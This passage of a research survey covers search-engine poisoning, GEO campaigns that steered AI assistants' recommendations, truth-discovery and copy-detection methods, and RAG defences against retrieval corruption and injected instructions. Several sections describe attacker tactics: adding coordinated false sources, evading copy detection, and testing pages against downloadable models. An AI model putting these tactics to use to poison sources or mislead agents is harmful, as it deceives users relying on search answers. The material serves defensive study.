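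### Demoting and seizing counterfeit shops

Wang and colleagues searched Google daily from November 2013 to July 2014 for 16 categories of luxury goods, using 100 phrases for each and checking the first 100 results. They recorded 2.8 million poisoned results, which led to 7,484 shops selling counterfeits. The results sent users to these shops through 27,000 "doorway" sites, most of them hacked. In the five worst-affected categories, between 31% and 42% of results were poisoned at the peak.

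To estimate sales, the researchers started 1,408 orders and stopped before paying. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the difference between two test order numbers gave an upper limit on the number of customers in between.

A campaign's orders generally rose and fell with its visibility in search results. In December 2013, most results from KEY, a large campaign, dropped out of the first 100, and Google labelled half of the rest as hacked. Orders fell, and the campaign's shops stopped processing them. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had caused the drop or the spammers had given up. Another campaign almost disappeared from the first ten results in March 2014 but kept hundreds of places in the first 100, and its orders stayed high, so moving spam off the first page may not be enough to reduce orders.

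Warning labels did little. Google put "This site may be hacked" on only 2.5% of the poisoned results, partly because it usually labelled a site's home page rather than the hacked pages deeper in the site. The label typically took between 13 and 32 days to appear.

The brands, meanwhile, went to court to seize the shops' web addresses. Two firms acting for them seized nearly 40,000 addresses in about two years, but these included only 290 of the shops in the study, or 3.9%. Those shops had been running for seven to ten weeks on average before they were seized. Sellers redirected customers from 187 of the 290 to new shops, typically within one or two weeks and in one case in less than 24 hours.

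### Four years of hijacked pharmacy searches

*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) tracked a similar scheme from April 2010 to September 2013. Criminals hacked reputable websites and sent visitors who arrived from a drug search to an unlicensed pharmacy. The researchers collected Google's results for up to 218 drug-related queries a day.

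Of the 1.6 million results analysed from November 2010 onwards, 39% redirected people in this way, 17% were unlicensed pharmacies and 0.2% were licensed pharmacies. Redirects were the most common type of result even for harmless queries, such as those about side effects, so they also reached people who weren't looking for illegal sellers.

The table shows what happened to the share of redirecting results after three changes to search and browsers.

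| Change | What happened to redirecting results |
|---|---|
| Google demoted low-quality pages (February 2011) | Fell by 2.3 percentage points, then rose by 15.5 between April and June |
| Google gradually stopped telling websites what their visitors had searched for (October 2011 to March 2012) | Rose by 9.9 points |
| Firefox, Safari and Chrome switched to encrypted search (July 2012 to January 2013) | Stopped growing, then declined during 2013 |

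The second change should have hurt the attackers, whose software used the search terms to decide whom to redirect. But Google had announced it well in advance to help honest sites, and this gave the attackers time to prepare too. The decline after the third change may be a coincidence. As redirects became rarer, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common, so some sellers had probably just changed methods.

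Hacked sites also got cleaned up faster, with the median time falling from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by late 2013. But the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012. If attackers hack four times as many sites and each lasts half as long, total exposure still doubles.

The problem continued after the study. A later survey of Google results in 12 European countries found hacked links to erectile dysfunction drugs in every country, according to the University of Pécs' *How illegal pharmaceutical distributors are poisoning online search results*.

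### The price of starting again

The economics of spam help explain why these measures had so little effect. A spammer's profit from one web address is roughly:

*profit = days before removal × sales per day × profit per sale − cost of replacing the address*

Wang and colleagues' figures for a counterfeit Chanel shop show how much the economics can favor counterfeiters. The shop had 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and about one in 151 led to an order, or about ten a day. A counterfeit handbag that sold for $250 could cost as little as $20 to make, so ten completed orders a day would leave $2,300 before shipping and other costs. A new web address cost a few dollars, while seizing one cost 50 to 100 times as much. The shop changed its address twice that summer and had already left the first one when the brand's lawyers seized it.

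Faster seizures would hardly hurt a seller who keeps a spare address ready. Demotion reduces daily sales, which are harder to replace than an address, but only if the search engine finds most of a campaign's doorways. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend acting against whole campaigns instead of single pages.

Another option is to target something that many spammers share. The team completed purchases from 16 shops in 12 campaigns, and just three banks processed them all. In the pharmacy scheme, an average of 41 intermediaries a day passed visitors from hacked sites to pharmacies, although about a quarter of the hacked sites used no intermediary. Leontiadis and colleagues found that these intermediaries were concentrated on seven hosting networks. When one network apparently expelled them in 2013, some moved to another, so the researchers propose that the networks act together.

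Neither team tested these proposals, so their studies don't establish that raising spammers' costs works better than detecting their pages. They show that removing pages achieves little when the replacements are cheap. Detection may also have been too weak to put much pressure on spammers. For *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) infiltrated a network of hacked sites used for search spam. They found that the network was modest in size and its sites changed slowly, which suggests that its operators seldom had to replace them.

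A search company can sometimes suppress one trick almost completely. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) reports that the number of illicit promotional texts found in Bing fell from 458,710 in November 2022 to 672 a year later. The researchers had alerted Bing in October 2023 and believe its response explains the drop. Google's results still contained 5.1 million such texts.

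### A year of product reviews

Much search spam is legal and looks like ordinary publishing, which makes it harder to define. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues studied reviews with affiliate links, which pay the reviewer a commission when a reader buys something. About every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, they sent 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" to Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which passes on Google's results) and saved the first 20 results.

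Only a small share of product reviews on the web contain affiliate links, but most of the highly ranked ones did. Higher-ranked pages were also longer and more repetitive on average. These averages over millions of results are weak evidence about any one page, and an affiliate link doesn't make a review dishonest. Still, the researchers found large-scale affiliate spam in all three search engines.

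They also ran the queries on a research search engine that uses only BM25 word matching, and it returned much less affiliate content and spam. It searched a different collection of pages, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that spammers have not adapted to it, since ranking well in a research tool earns no money.

Bevendorff and colleagues found that ranking updates, especially Google's, improved results only temporarily. Google made 11 substantial updates during their study. Similarly, after Google's 2011 update, redirecting results fell briefly and then rose well above their earlier level.

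### Rules against borrowing a reputation

In 2024, Google introduced rules against three practices, including scaled content abuse and expired domain abuse. Scaled content abuse means producing many pages of little value to readers, mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether a person or an AI writes them. Expired domain abuse means buying an expired domain name and filling the site with low-value content to profit from the domain's past reputation. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

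The last rule, on site reputation, covers pages that outsiders place on an established site mainly to benefit from its ranking, such as a loan company's reviews on an educational site. Google says it generally presumes that a page, even a new one, is as good as the rest of its domain. This presumption is much like an agent's source preference and can be exploited in the same way. When deciding whether to make an exception, Google's reviewers consider how much the site's owner controls the page. For example, they check whether it names a responsible editor and whether the same text appears on other sites.

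Google's site reputation rule does not cover forums and other sites designed for users' posts, which include many of the open platforms that AI search often cites. Google has a separate rule against spam on those sites.

News publishers objected to the rule. Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) reports that they argued sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are a normal source of income, which a manual action could cut off almost overnight. medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that they also accused Google of distorting competition. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

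Google defended the policy but changed its enforcement. Since August 30, 2026, manual actions under the policy no longer affect search results shown in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google may instead treat part of a site as separate and rank it on its own merits, though that part doesn't immediately lose the benefit of the main site's standing. The same page can now rank differently in Paris and New York, so researchers could compare results in the two places to estimate how much manual actions add to automatic ranking.

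### Extending the rules to AI answers

In May 2026, Google stated that its spam rules also cover AI-written answers, but it added no new kind of penalty. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to appear in these answers. Google usually ranks sites that break the rules lower or removes them from search results. It also completed a spam update in June, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), but the update alone is not evidence that Google acted against sites that manipulate AI answers.

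China's government has taken a more direct approach. In March 2026, the national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major AI assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. The Cyberspace Administration of China then began a campaign against misuse of AI, and later called malicious GEO marketing a form of data poisoning.

Such marketing was still reaching AI answers seven months after the broadcast. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO company to promote a fictitious business, then used client names to trace other accounts that seemed to belong to the same operation. They found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 they examined closely had published about 466,000 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

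In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for recommendations in categories that the network promoted. The network's accounts had written at least 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including copies on other sites and every page that mentions the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages may be genuine coverage. In a larger set of questions to eight of the assistants, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and leading brands 68% of the time. The researchers chose questions that the network was targeting, and they don't know how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles.

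Each article looked fairly ordinary, so a content classifier would have trouble catching it. The accounts were easier to recognise because they promoted several clients, shared titles or posted about the same client at almost the same time. A person checked a sample of the accounts identified this way and found that 92% belonged to the network. Platforms can look for these patterns across all their accounts, whereas an agent sees only the few pages its search returns.

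### What a search company has that fixed weights lack

A search company can change its ranking whenever spammers find a new trick, but a model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again. Wording or a web address that fools the model today will probably still fool it next month.

Search companies can also learn from what people click. People may click on a convincing fake, but companies can still use clicks to identify pages that disappoint almost everyone. AI companies without a search engine may soon get similar data. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU is requiring Google to share daily search records with rival search engines and AI chatbots at cost-based prices.

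Secrecy also helps search companies resist manipulation. Google publishes its rules but not the weight of each ranking signal, and it forbids automated queries that check how a page ranks. Open-weight models lack this protection, because someone who wants to fool one can download it and test thousands of versions of a page without anyone noticing.

Search companies can also deter spam by punishing sites, a deterrent that a model's weights don't provide. If a site keeps trying to get around Google's rules, Google may remove more of its pages from search. This gives an honest publisher a reason to keep spam off its site, though it matters less to someone who can buy a new web address for a few dollars.

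An agent that uses a search engine gets some of this protection, because it never sees the spam that the search engine removes. The protection is weaker when the agent reads far down the results or runs a narrow search that few good pages match. If the search engine demotes a bad page instead of removing it, the agent may still find the page and choose it because it trusts the site.

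## Estimating credibility when sources may be lying or copying

We can judge a site by how other people treat it, using links, clicks and penalties, or by comparing its claims with those of other sites. To judge sites by their claims, we need to know which claims are true, but that depends on which sites are reliable. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate both at once.

### A loop between claims and sources

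TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, treats a source as reliable if its claims are probably true, and a claim as probably true if reliable sources make it. Later methods use other formulas but commonly follow these steps:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. For each question, use the sources' accuracies to estimate the probability that each answer is true.
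3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, carry out the second step by adding up weighted votes. If the sources are independent, each one's vote has this weight:

*weight = ln(number of possible wrong answers × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))*

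For a yes-or-no question, which has only one possible wrong answer, adding these weights is the same as multiplying the odds in the odds rule. The loop doesn't need expert ratings or links, but it can settle on wrong answers if enough sources share the same errors.

In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five and the second about three. The third is right about only two, but the other two sources copied it, and one of them added another mistake. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. If we score the sources by how often they agree with the majority, the copied source gets 100% and the fully correct source gets 40%, so a second vote weighted by these scores favors the copied source even more. The TruthFinder algorithm also accepted all five of the copied source's answers, even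 though it lowers its confidence scores to allow for copying.

An adversary can produce this pattern on purpose by creating several sites that agree. In simulations with many copiers, Dong and colleagues found that methods that estimated accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a simple majority vote.

### Six sites, one opinion

Suppose a question has a yes or no answer and the odds start at 1 to 1. A site that is right 90% of the time answers yes, which makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of yes. Six sites that are each right 60% of the time answer no. If they are independent, each multiplies the odds of no by 1.5, and together they multiply them by about 11.4. The six weak sites slightly outweigh the strong one, so the final odds are about 1.3 to 1 in favour of no.

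If five of the six sites copied the sixth, they add no evidence to its report. The six sites then give odds of only 1.5 to 1 for no, and the overall odds favor yes by 6 to 1. Which answer is more likely therefore depends on how the six sites got their information, and this may not be clear from their pages.

False news has often spread when sources copied one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

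Some pages state where a claim came from, for example "according to AP". *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* instructs its reward model to group pages by "evidence root" rather than by outlet. Two newspapers that reprint the same agency story count as one root, while two that sent their own reporters to the same event count as two.

Language models don't always use the information they have about where reports came from. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models accepted far more false claims about invented people when they saw three reports instead of one, and a note explaining that the reports were reprints of a single wire story made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take the note into account. The experimenters wrote that note themselves, but on the web an adversary can write a false one. *Evidence Integration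 in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone who controls a text can give it whatever advantage a claimed origin brings.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

Dong and colleagues' method detects copying without relying on what sites say about themselves. Two accurate sources will often agree because they are both right. But there are usually many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources will seldom make the same mistake:

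*chance that two independent sources share an error = error rate² ÷ number of possible wrong answers*

If two independent sources each have an error rate of 20%, and there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, the chance that they give the same wrong answer is 0.04%. If one source copies 80% of its answers from the other, the chance rises to about 16%, so each shared wrong answer multiplies the odds of copying by 400. Each shared correct answer multiplies those odds by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

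For example, suppose the odds of copying start at 1 to 4, and two sites share ten correct answers and disagree on five questions. The odds against copying are then about 2,000 to 1. If the sites also share two errors, each error multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, bringing them to about 79 to 1 in favour. Shared errors are much weaker evidence of copying on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. The same formulas then multiply the odds by only about 4 for each shared error.

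The method considers a site more likely to be the copier if the answers it shares with another site are much more or less accurate than the rest of its answers. It then reduces each vote according to the chance that the source copied it. In the six-site example, suppose the method is 99% sure that each pair is connected and assumes that copiers take 80% of their answers from others. The six votes count as about 1.3, which gives odds of 1.7 to 1 instead of 11.4 to 1.

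Spotting a shared error requires knowing the right answer, so copy detection has to be part of the loop that estimates the answers. Dong and colleagues stress that it must start in the first round. Otherwise a widely copied error can win the first vote, and the copiers then appear to share a correct answer, which is weak evidence of copying.

They tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books, and checked 100 of the results against the books' covers. Simple voting got 71% right. Estimating the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most got 58% right, so being widely copied was no sign of accuracy.

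### How many false sources it takes

Dong and colleagues also attacked their own method. They simulated 25 ordinary sources, 20 of which copied from the other five, and added false sources that all gave the same wrong answer to one or more target questions. On the remaining questions, one false source answered independently, while the other false sources copied some of its answers and chose the rest at random.

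| How the false sources answered other questions | Questions targeted | False sources needed |
|---|---|---|
| All copied the first one exactly | 1 | 1,000 were not enough |
| Copied 80% of answers from a source that was half wrong | 1 | About 500 |
| Copied 50% of answers from a source that was half wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Copied 80% of answers from a source that was always right | 1 | 4 |
| Copied 80% of answers from a source that was always right | 5 | More than 700 |
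| Copied 50% of answers from a source that was half wrong | 50 | 100 at most |

Copy detection is very effective against crude duplicates, but a careful adversary can avoid it by making the false sites differ from each other or by keeping them accurate on everything except one lie. The second tactic works because shared correct answers are weak evidence of copying, and the lie doesn't count as a shared error once the method has labeled it as true. The method protects better against accurate-looking sources that lie about several things, but someone promoting one product may need only one lie.

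*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) tested TruthFinder and three other truth-discovery methods by adding false identities that all gave the same wrong answer. All four methods collapsed once a question had roughly as many false identities as honest sources behind its best-supported answer. This took between five and ten false identities per book in a bookshop dataset, and about 20 per question in a dataset of crowdsourced labels. If the same threshold holds for web pages, about two false pages would be enough to defeat these methods on a question that only two honest pages answer.

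The proposed alternative ranks sources by records that existed before the dispute, such as how many books a shop had already listed or how well a worker had done on a separate test. New identities have no such record, so they can't outrank established sources, however many there are. This protection depends on attackers being unable to acquire a record, but on the web they can buy an old site. Two of the truth-discovery methods did better than the alternative on the crowdsourced data when there were fewer false identities.

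### Separating a site's errors from the reader's

A program that compares claims across the web first has to extract them from pages, and it can misread them. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) describe a method developed at Google to keep these mistakes from damaging a site's score. They had found in earlier work that extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves.

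In their example, five extraction programs process eight pages. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two falsely give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Because some of the programs make mistakes, the extracted data contains 12 reports of each nationality. A method that treats every combination of page and program as a separate source produces a tie.

Knowledge-Based Trust separately estimates whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true. It also estimates how accurate each site is, and how often each extraction program reports claims that aren't on the page or misses ones that are. If three generally reliable programs find "American" on a page and an unreliable one finds "Kenyan", the method attributes the error to the unreliable program rather than to the page. It then uses these judgements to update its estimates for sites and programs, and repeats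 the process.

The researchers applied this to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, each with at least five facts that the method classified as correctly extracted. In a random sample of 2,000 sites, the scores had almost no relation to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were among the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

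The researchers also manually checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can therefore find accurate sites that few others link to, which link-based methods tend to miss.

Most of the sites that failed the check had too few informative facts. A site about Hindi films, for instance, can earn a high score by repeatedly stating that its films are in Hindi. An adversary could do the same on purpose to build a good record before lying. Dong and colleagues suggest giving trivial facts less weight and ignoring facts unrelated to a site's main subject. They did not solve the copying problem at this scale because existing copy-detection methods could not yet handle billions of sources.

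Setting the starting accuracies using Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of giving every site 80%, also reduced the average squared error in the estimated probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054, although Freebase supplied many of the answers used to measure that error. Like TrustRank's seed sites, a trusted set of facts gives the loop a starting point that an adversary can't change by creating more websites.

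### Cross-checking sources for a language model

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts the loop to systems that retrieve documents for a language model. For each source separately, the model answers a set of test questions from that source's documents or says that it doesn't know. A second program removes answers that the documents don't support. The system then groups answers with the same meaning and takes a vote. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, and this determines its weight in the next round.

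When a user asks a question, the system goes down the list of sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant documents, then takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, stopping at four reduced the amount of text processed by 99%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The researchers' hardest test simulated nine sources. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and adversaries 10%, and each source had relevant documents for 60% of the questions. The table shows the share of correct answers on one set of questions with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

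| Adversaries among nine sources | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Votes weighted by estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

The weighted vote was always within one percentage point of a version that knew each source's true reliability. The loop could identify two honest sources among seven adversaries because the adversaries were not working together. Each picked one of nine wrong answers at random. With seven adversaries, the right answer gets an average of 1.5 votes per question, while the nine wrong answers share about 3.8 votes, or roughly 0.4 each. If all seven had agreed on the same wrong answer, it would have received all 3.8 votes, and the loop would have rated the adversaries as reliable and the honest sources as unreliable.

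Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 18%, 54% and 66%, close to the shares of their claims that fact-checks had found to be true (17%, 61% and 74%). The search results may have included published fact-checks of the same claims, which would make the task easier than judging a source that nobody has fact-checked. The researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to compare a claim with. If someone hacked a reliable account and used it to spread falsehoods, the account would also keep its old score until the next update.

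### Predicting credibility from links and text

When there are too few claims to check, a program can predict a site's credibility by comparing it with sites that experts have already rated. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built monthly maps of the web, each with at least 45 million domains and about a billion links, and collected text from the sites. They trained programs on this data to predict Lin and colleagues' expert scores for news sites, on a scale from 0 to 1.

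| What the prediction used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The average score for every site | 0.167 |
| GPT-5-mini's rating of the domain name | 0.162 |
| GPT-5-mini's rating with web search | 0.158 |
| Links | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

The language model did only slightly better than giving every site the average score. This may understate its knowledge if it ranked the sites roughly correctly but used the scale differently from the experts. The trained programs had learned that scale from examples. Even the best trained program was off by more than 0.5 on at least one site, which is a serious error for anyone relying on that site.

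Kondrup and colleagues also trained programs to classify a larger collection of 662,575 domains as reliable or unreliable, and the best was 85% accurate. About 98% of the labels in this collection come from lists made to detect phishing. A program trained only on the misinformation labels was right 47% of the time on the full collection, below the 53% it would have scored by always giving the same answer, so the signs that a site steals passwords evidently differ from the signs that it publishes false news.

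The web's links also change quickly. Only 19% of the links found across three consecutive months appeared in all three. A links-only program from October fell from 73% to 48% accuracy on November's web, while a program that also used text stayed at 81%.

These experiments measured accuracy on existing sites, whose owners had no reason to fool this predictor. Someone who wanted to fool it could buy links from reputable sites or copy an honest site's text. The researchers also offer public software that returns credibility scores, which is useful to honest developers but could help an adversary test a new site.

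### Specialists, newcomers and dissenters

Most truth-discovery methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes. Suppose a site publishes 900 claims about medicine, 95% of them true, and 100 about investments, half of them true. Its overall accuracy of 90.5% greatly overstates the reliability of its investment claims.

Scoring each subject separately fixes this, but leaves less evidence for each score. If a source is right 80% of the time, an estimate based on 1,000 independent claims will typically be off by about 1 percentage point, and one based on ten claims by about 13. As a compromise, Knowledge-Based Trust starts with narrow categories, such as the birth dates on one site, and merges those that contain too few facts. Separate scores also make it harder for an adversary to earn trust with easy facts about one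 subject and then use that trust to lie about another.

Sources that are right when most others are wrong are harder to score. Voting among independent, equally accurate sources favours the right answer only if each source is more likely to give it than any particular wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, each must be right more than half the time. If there are ten equally common wrong answers, being right more than one time in 11 is enough. But when enough sites share a misconception, the wrong answer is more common than the right one, so a site that corrects it loses the vote and the loop lowers its accuracy score.

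If the other sites all copied one report, copy detection can keep them from outvoting the dissenting site. It can't help if they made the same mistake independently, and it can make the results worse when the majority is right. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tested methods that give less weight to AI agents whose answers tend to agree, for example because they share a base model. These methods improved the results when the largest such group was weaker than the other agents, but worsened them when it was the strongest.

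The attack experiments involve the same trade-off, since six false sources that seemed independent could overturn the answer of 25 ordinary ones. Dong and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a few independent sources can correct an error that more accurate sources have made. The claims alone may not be enough to tell whether six dissenting sites are honest or colluding, but outside evidence can settle the question, such as a court record, a measurement or a later event.

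New sites pose a similar problem because they have no claims to check. If a method starts every site at 80%, a new site outranks an established one with a record of 70%, so an adversary can gain by replacing a site that has a bad record with a new one. A low starting score removes this advantage, but then an honest new site has little influence until other sources confirm enough of its claims, which may take a long time if it reports things nobody else has covered.

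## Defences inside the agent

An estimate of a site's reliability helps only if the agent acts on it, and models often fail to act even on their own ratings. A developer can respond by changing the model's instructions, training it further or changing how it reads search results.

### Specific instructions and general ones

Ashkinaze and colleagues gave a model a news site's figure, asked it to reconsider its answer, and tested four additions to that prompt. In one, they told the model to rate the site's reliability first and change its answer more for a reliable site. Source discernment was 0.089 with this addition, higher than the overall score of about 0.03 but still close to zero.

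The other additions mostly helped with different problems. Models kept more of their correct answers when prompted to check their original answer first. Step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of how well they responded to true and false claims. Describing the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but it also led models to change their answers too much and abandon correct ones.

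Song and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, models that relied too heavily on the site. Five models chose between two equally suitable products, one from a shop the model favoured and one from a shop it avoided. The researchers tried two instructions, one stating that the web address was unrelated to the product's price and the other that the avoided shop usually sold cheap products. The table also includes the full results of the test in which they added the same acceptable price to both products.

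| Model | Chose the favoured shop | Change when told the address was unrelated to price | Change when told the avoided shop was cheap | Change when both results gave the same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | −1.1 points | −17.1 points | −3.9 points |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | +1.0 | −12.5 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | −0.6 | −7.4 | −17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | +1.3 | −22.5 | −2.8 |
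| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | −0.1 | −11.8 | −28.3 |

The general instruction had almost no effect, much like Khan and colleagues' instruction to ignore preconceptions about news outlets. Ashkinaze and colleagues' instruction may have helped because it gave the models a way to use knowledge they were neglecting. In the shopping test, the general instruction ruled out one way of guessing a missing price but offered no alternative, which may be why it didn't help. The counter-assumption supplied a different guess, and the added price made guessing unnecessary.

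The counter-assumption is a poor permanent fix because a developer would have to know which shop each model avoids, and the statement that the shop is cheap may be false. If the product's page gives the price, the agent would do better to open the page and check.

### Training a model to discount copies

Instructions also usually failed to stop repeated claims from overturning models' source preferences, so Schuster and colleagues tried training. They used two copies of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw two conflicting tables once each. The other, the student, saw the same prompt and also a version in which one table appeared twice. Training adjusted the student to reduce this loss:

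*loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)*

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's version a probability of 60%, but repeating the rival table lowers the student's probability to 30%. D is then about 0.19, and training pushes the student back towards 60%. The first term keeps the student's original preferences from drifting.

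The training examples named only newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers then tested the student on government offices and social media accounts, with a prompt that told it to consider the sources' credibility. Before training, the model favoured a government office's table over an unsourced one by 29.6 points, but repeating the unsourced table shifted its answers by 45.9 points, enough to reverse the preference. After training, the preference was 21.5 points (72.5% of the original) and the repetition effect was 9.6 points (a 79.2% reduction), so the student would still favour the government office by about 12 points after repetition.

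The preference for government sources over social media accounts rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, and the repetition effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2. The preference then exceeded the repetition effect by only about 2 points.

These results come from one small model and reflect the combined effect of the training and the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the repeated tables were exact copies, which ordinary software could have deleted. The training did not include attacks in which an adversary writes three different pages making the same claim.

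Another approach is to train a model to use credibility labels supplied with each document. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 example by Pan and others. Such a model doesn't need to recognise the site, but somebody has to supply the labels, perhaps from reliability estimates computed outside the model. The better the model learns to follow labels, the more damage a wrong label can do. The system must also keep its labels separate from the page's text, or an adversary could write "high credibility" on a page.

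### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads all its search results together, one malicious page can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question from each page or small group of pages without seeing the rest, and the system then combines the answers.

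If the answers come from a fixed list, the system can take a vote. The winning answer is safe under this condition:

*winner's lead among the honest pages > number of malicious pages*

Suppose a search returns ten pages and an attacker can insert two, pushing out the bottom two. Of the eight honest pages that remain, six support answer A, one supports B and one has no answer. The two malicious pages can raise B's total to at most three votes against A's six, so A wins whatever they contain.

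If the attacker supplies six of the ten pages, the attacker wins by six votes to four even if all four honest pages support A. The model gives the wrong answer despite following the procedure correctly. Xiang and colleagues point out that useful honest pages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person relying only on those pages couldn't answer accurately. In a data void, an attacker may need only a few pages to gain a majority.

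Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer and keep those that appear in many of the answers. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the pages. Another version, better suited to long answers, has the model read each page separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token.

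On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct under attack, even if the attacker knew every detail of the defence. Attacks on the other questions might still fail. Most of the tests assumed one malicious page in ten. Against two known kinds of attack, RobustRAG cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

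### Adding the search engine's ranking

Reducing answers to keywords discards a lot of information. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep whole documents and use the search ranking to help choose among them:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops documents that don't help.
2. A second program checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Ten documents give 45 pairs.
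3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model writes its final answer from that set.

For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 agree with one another, and so do documents 1, 2 and 5, but documents 3 and 5 contradict each other, the system uses 1, 2 and 3.

The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini performed when given ten documents, one of which contained an instruction meant to hijack the answer. News questions are scored by accuracy, and another model scores the biographies from 0 to 100.

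| Task and method | No attack | Attack in first place | Attack in tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, no defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| News questions, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| News questions, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, no defence | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG's main advantage is on biographies, where RobustRAG lost about 20 points even without an attack. Attacks that used false statements instead of instructions gave similar results.

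Its guarantee applies if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. The chance of selecting a malicious document then shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. With eight honest documents, the checker's chance of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 6%, and with 16 it must be below about 3%. The checker was wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests also cover other kinds of judgement, so the results aren't directly comparable with these limits, but they make it doubtful that the guarantee holds in practice.

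Xiang and colleagues treat search rankings as open to manipulation by attackers, while Shen and colleagues argue that two decades of work against search spam have made high positions hard to reach. That argument is stronger for popular questions than for data voids, where few relevant pages exist.

In the method for ten documents, ranking only breaks ties, so a false high ranking does limited harm. A version for longer lists relies on ranking much more, because it draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents and gives each document 90% of the weight of the one above it. The top document appears in about four of the pairs, and the last one in almost none. On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 77% without an attack. It was still 77% when the last document was malicious, but fell to 69% when the first one was.

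### Detecting manipulative rewriting

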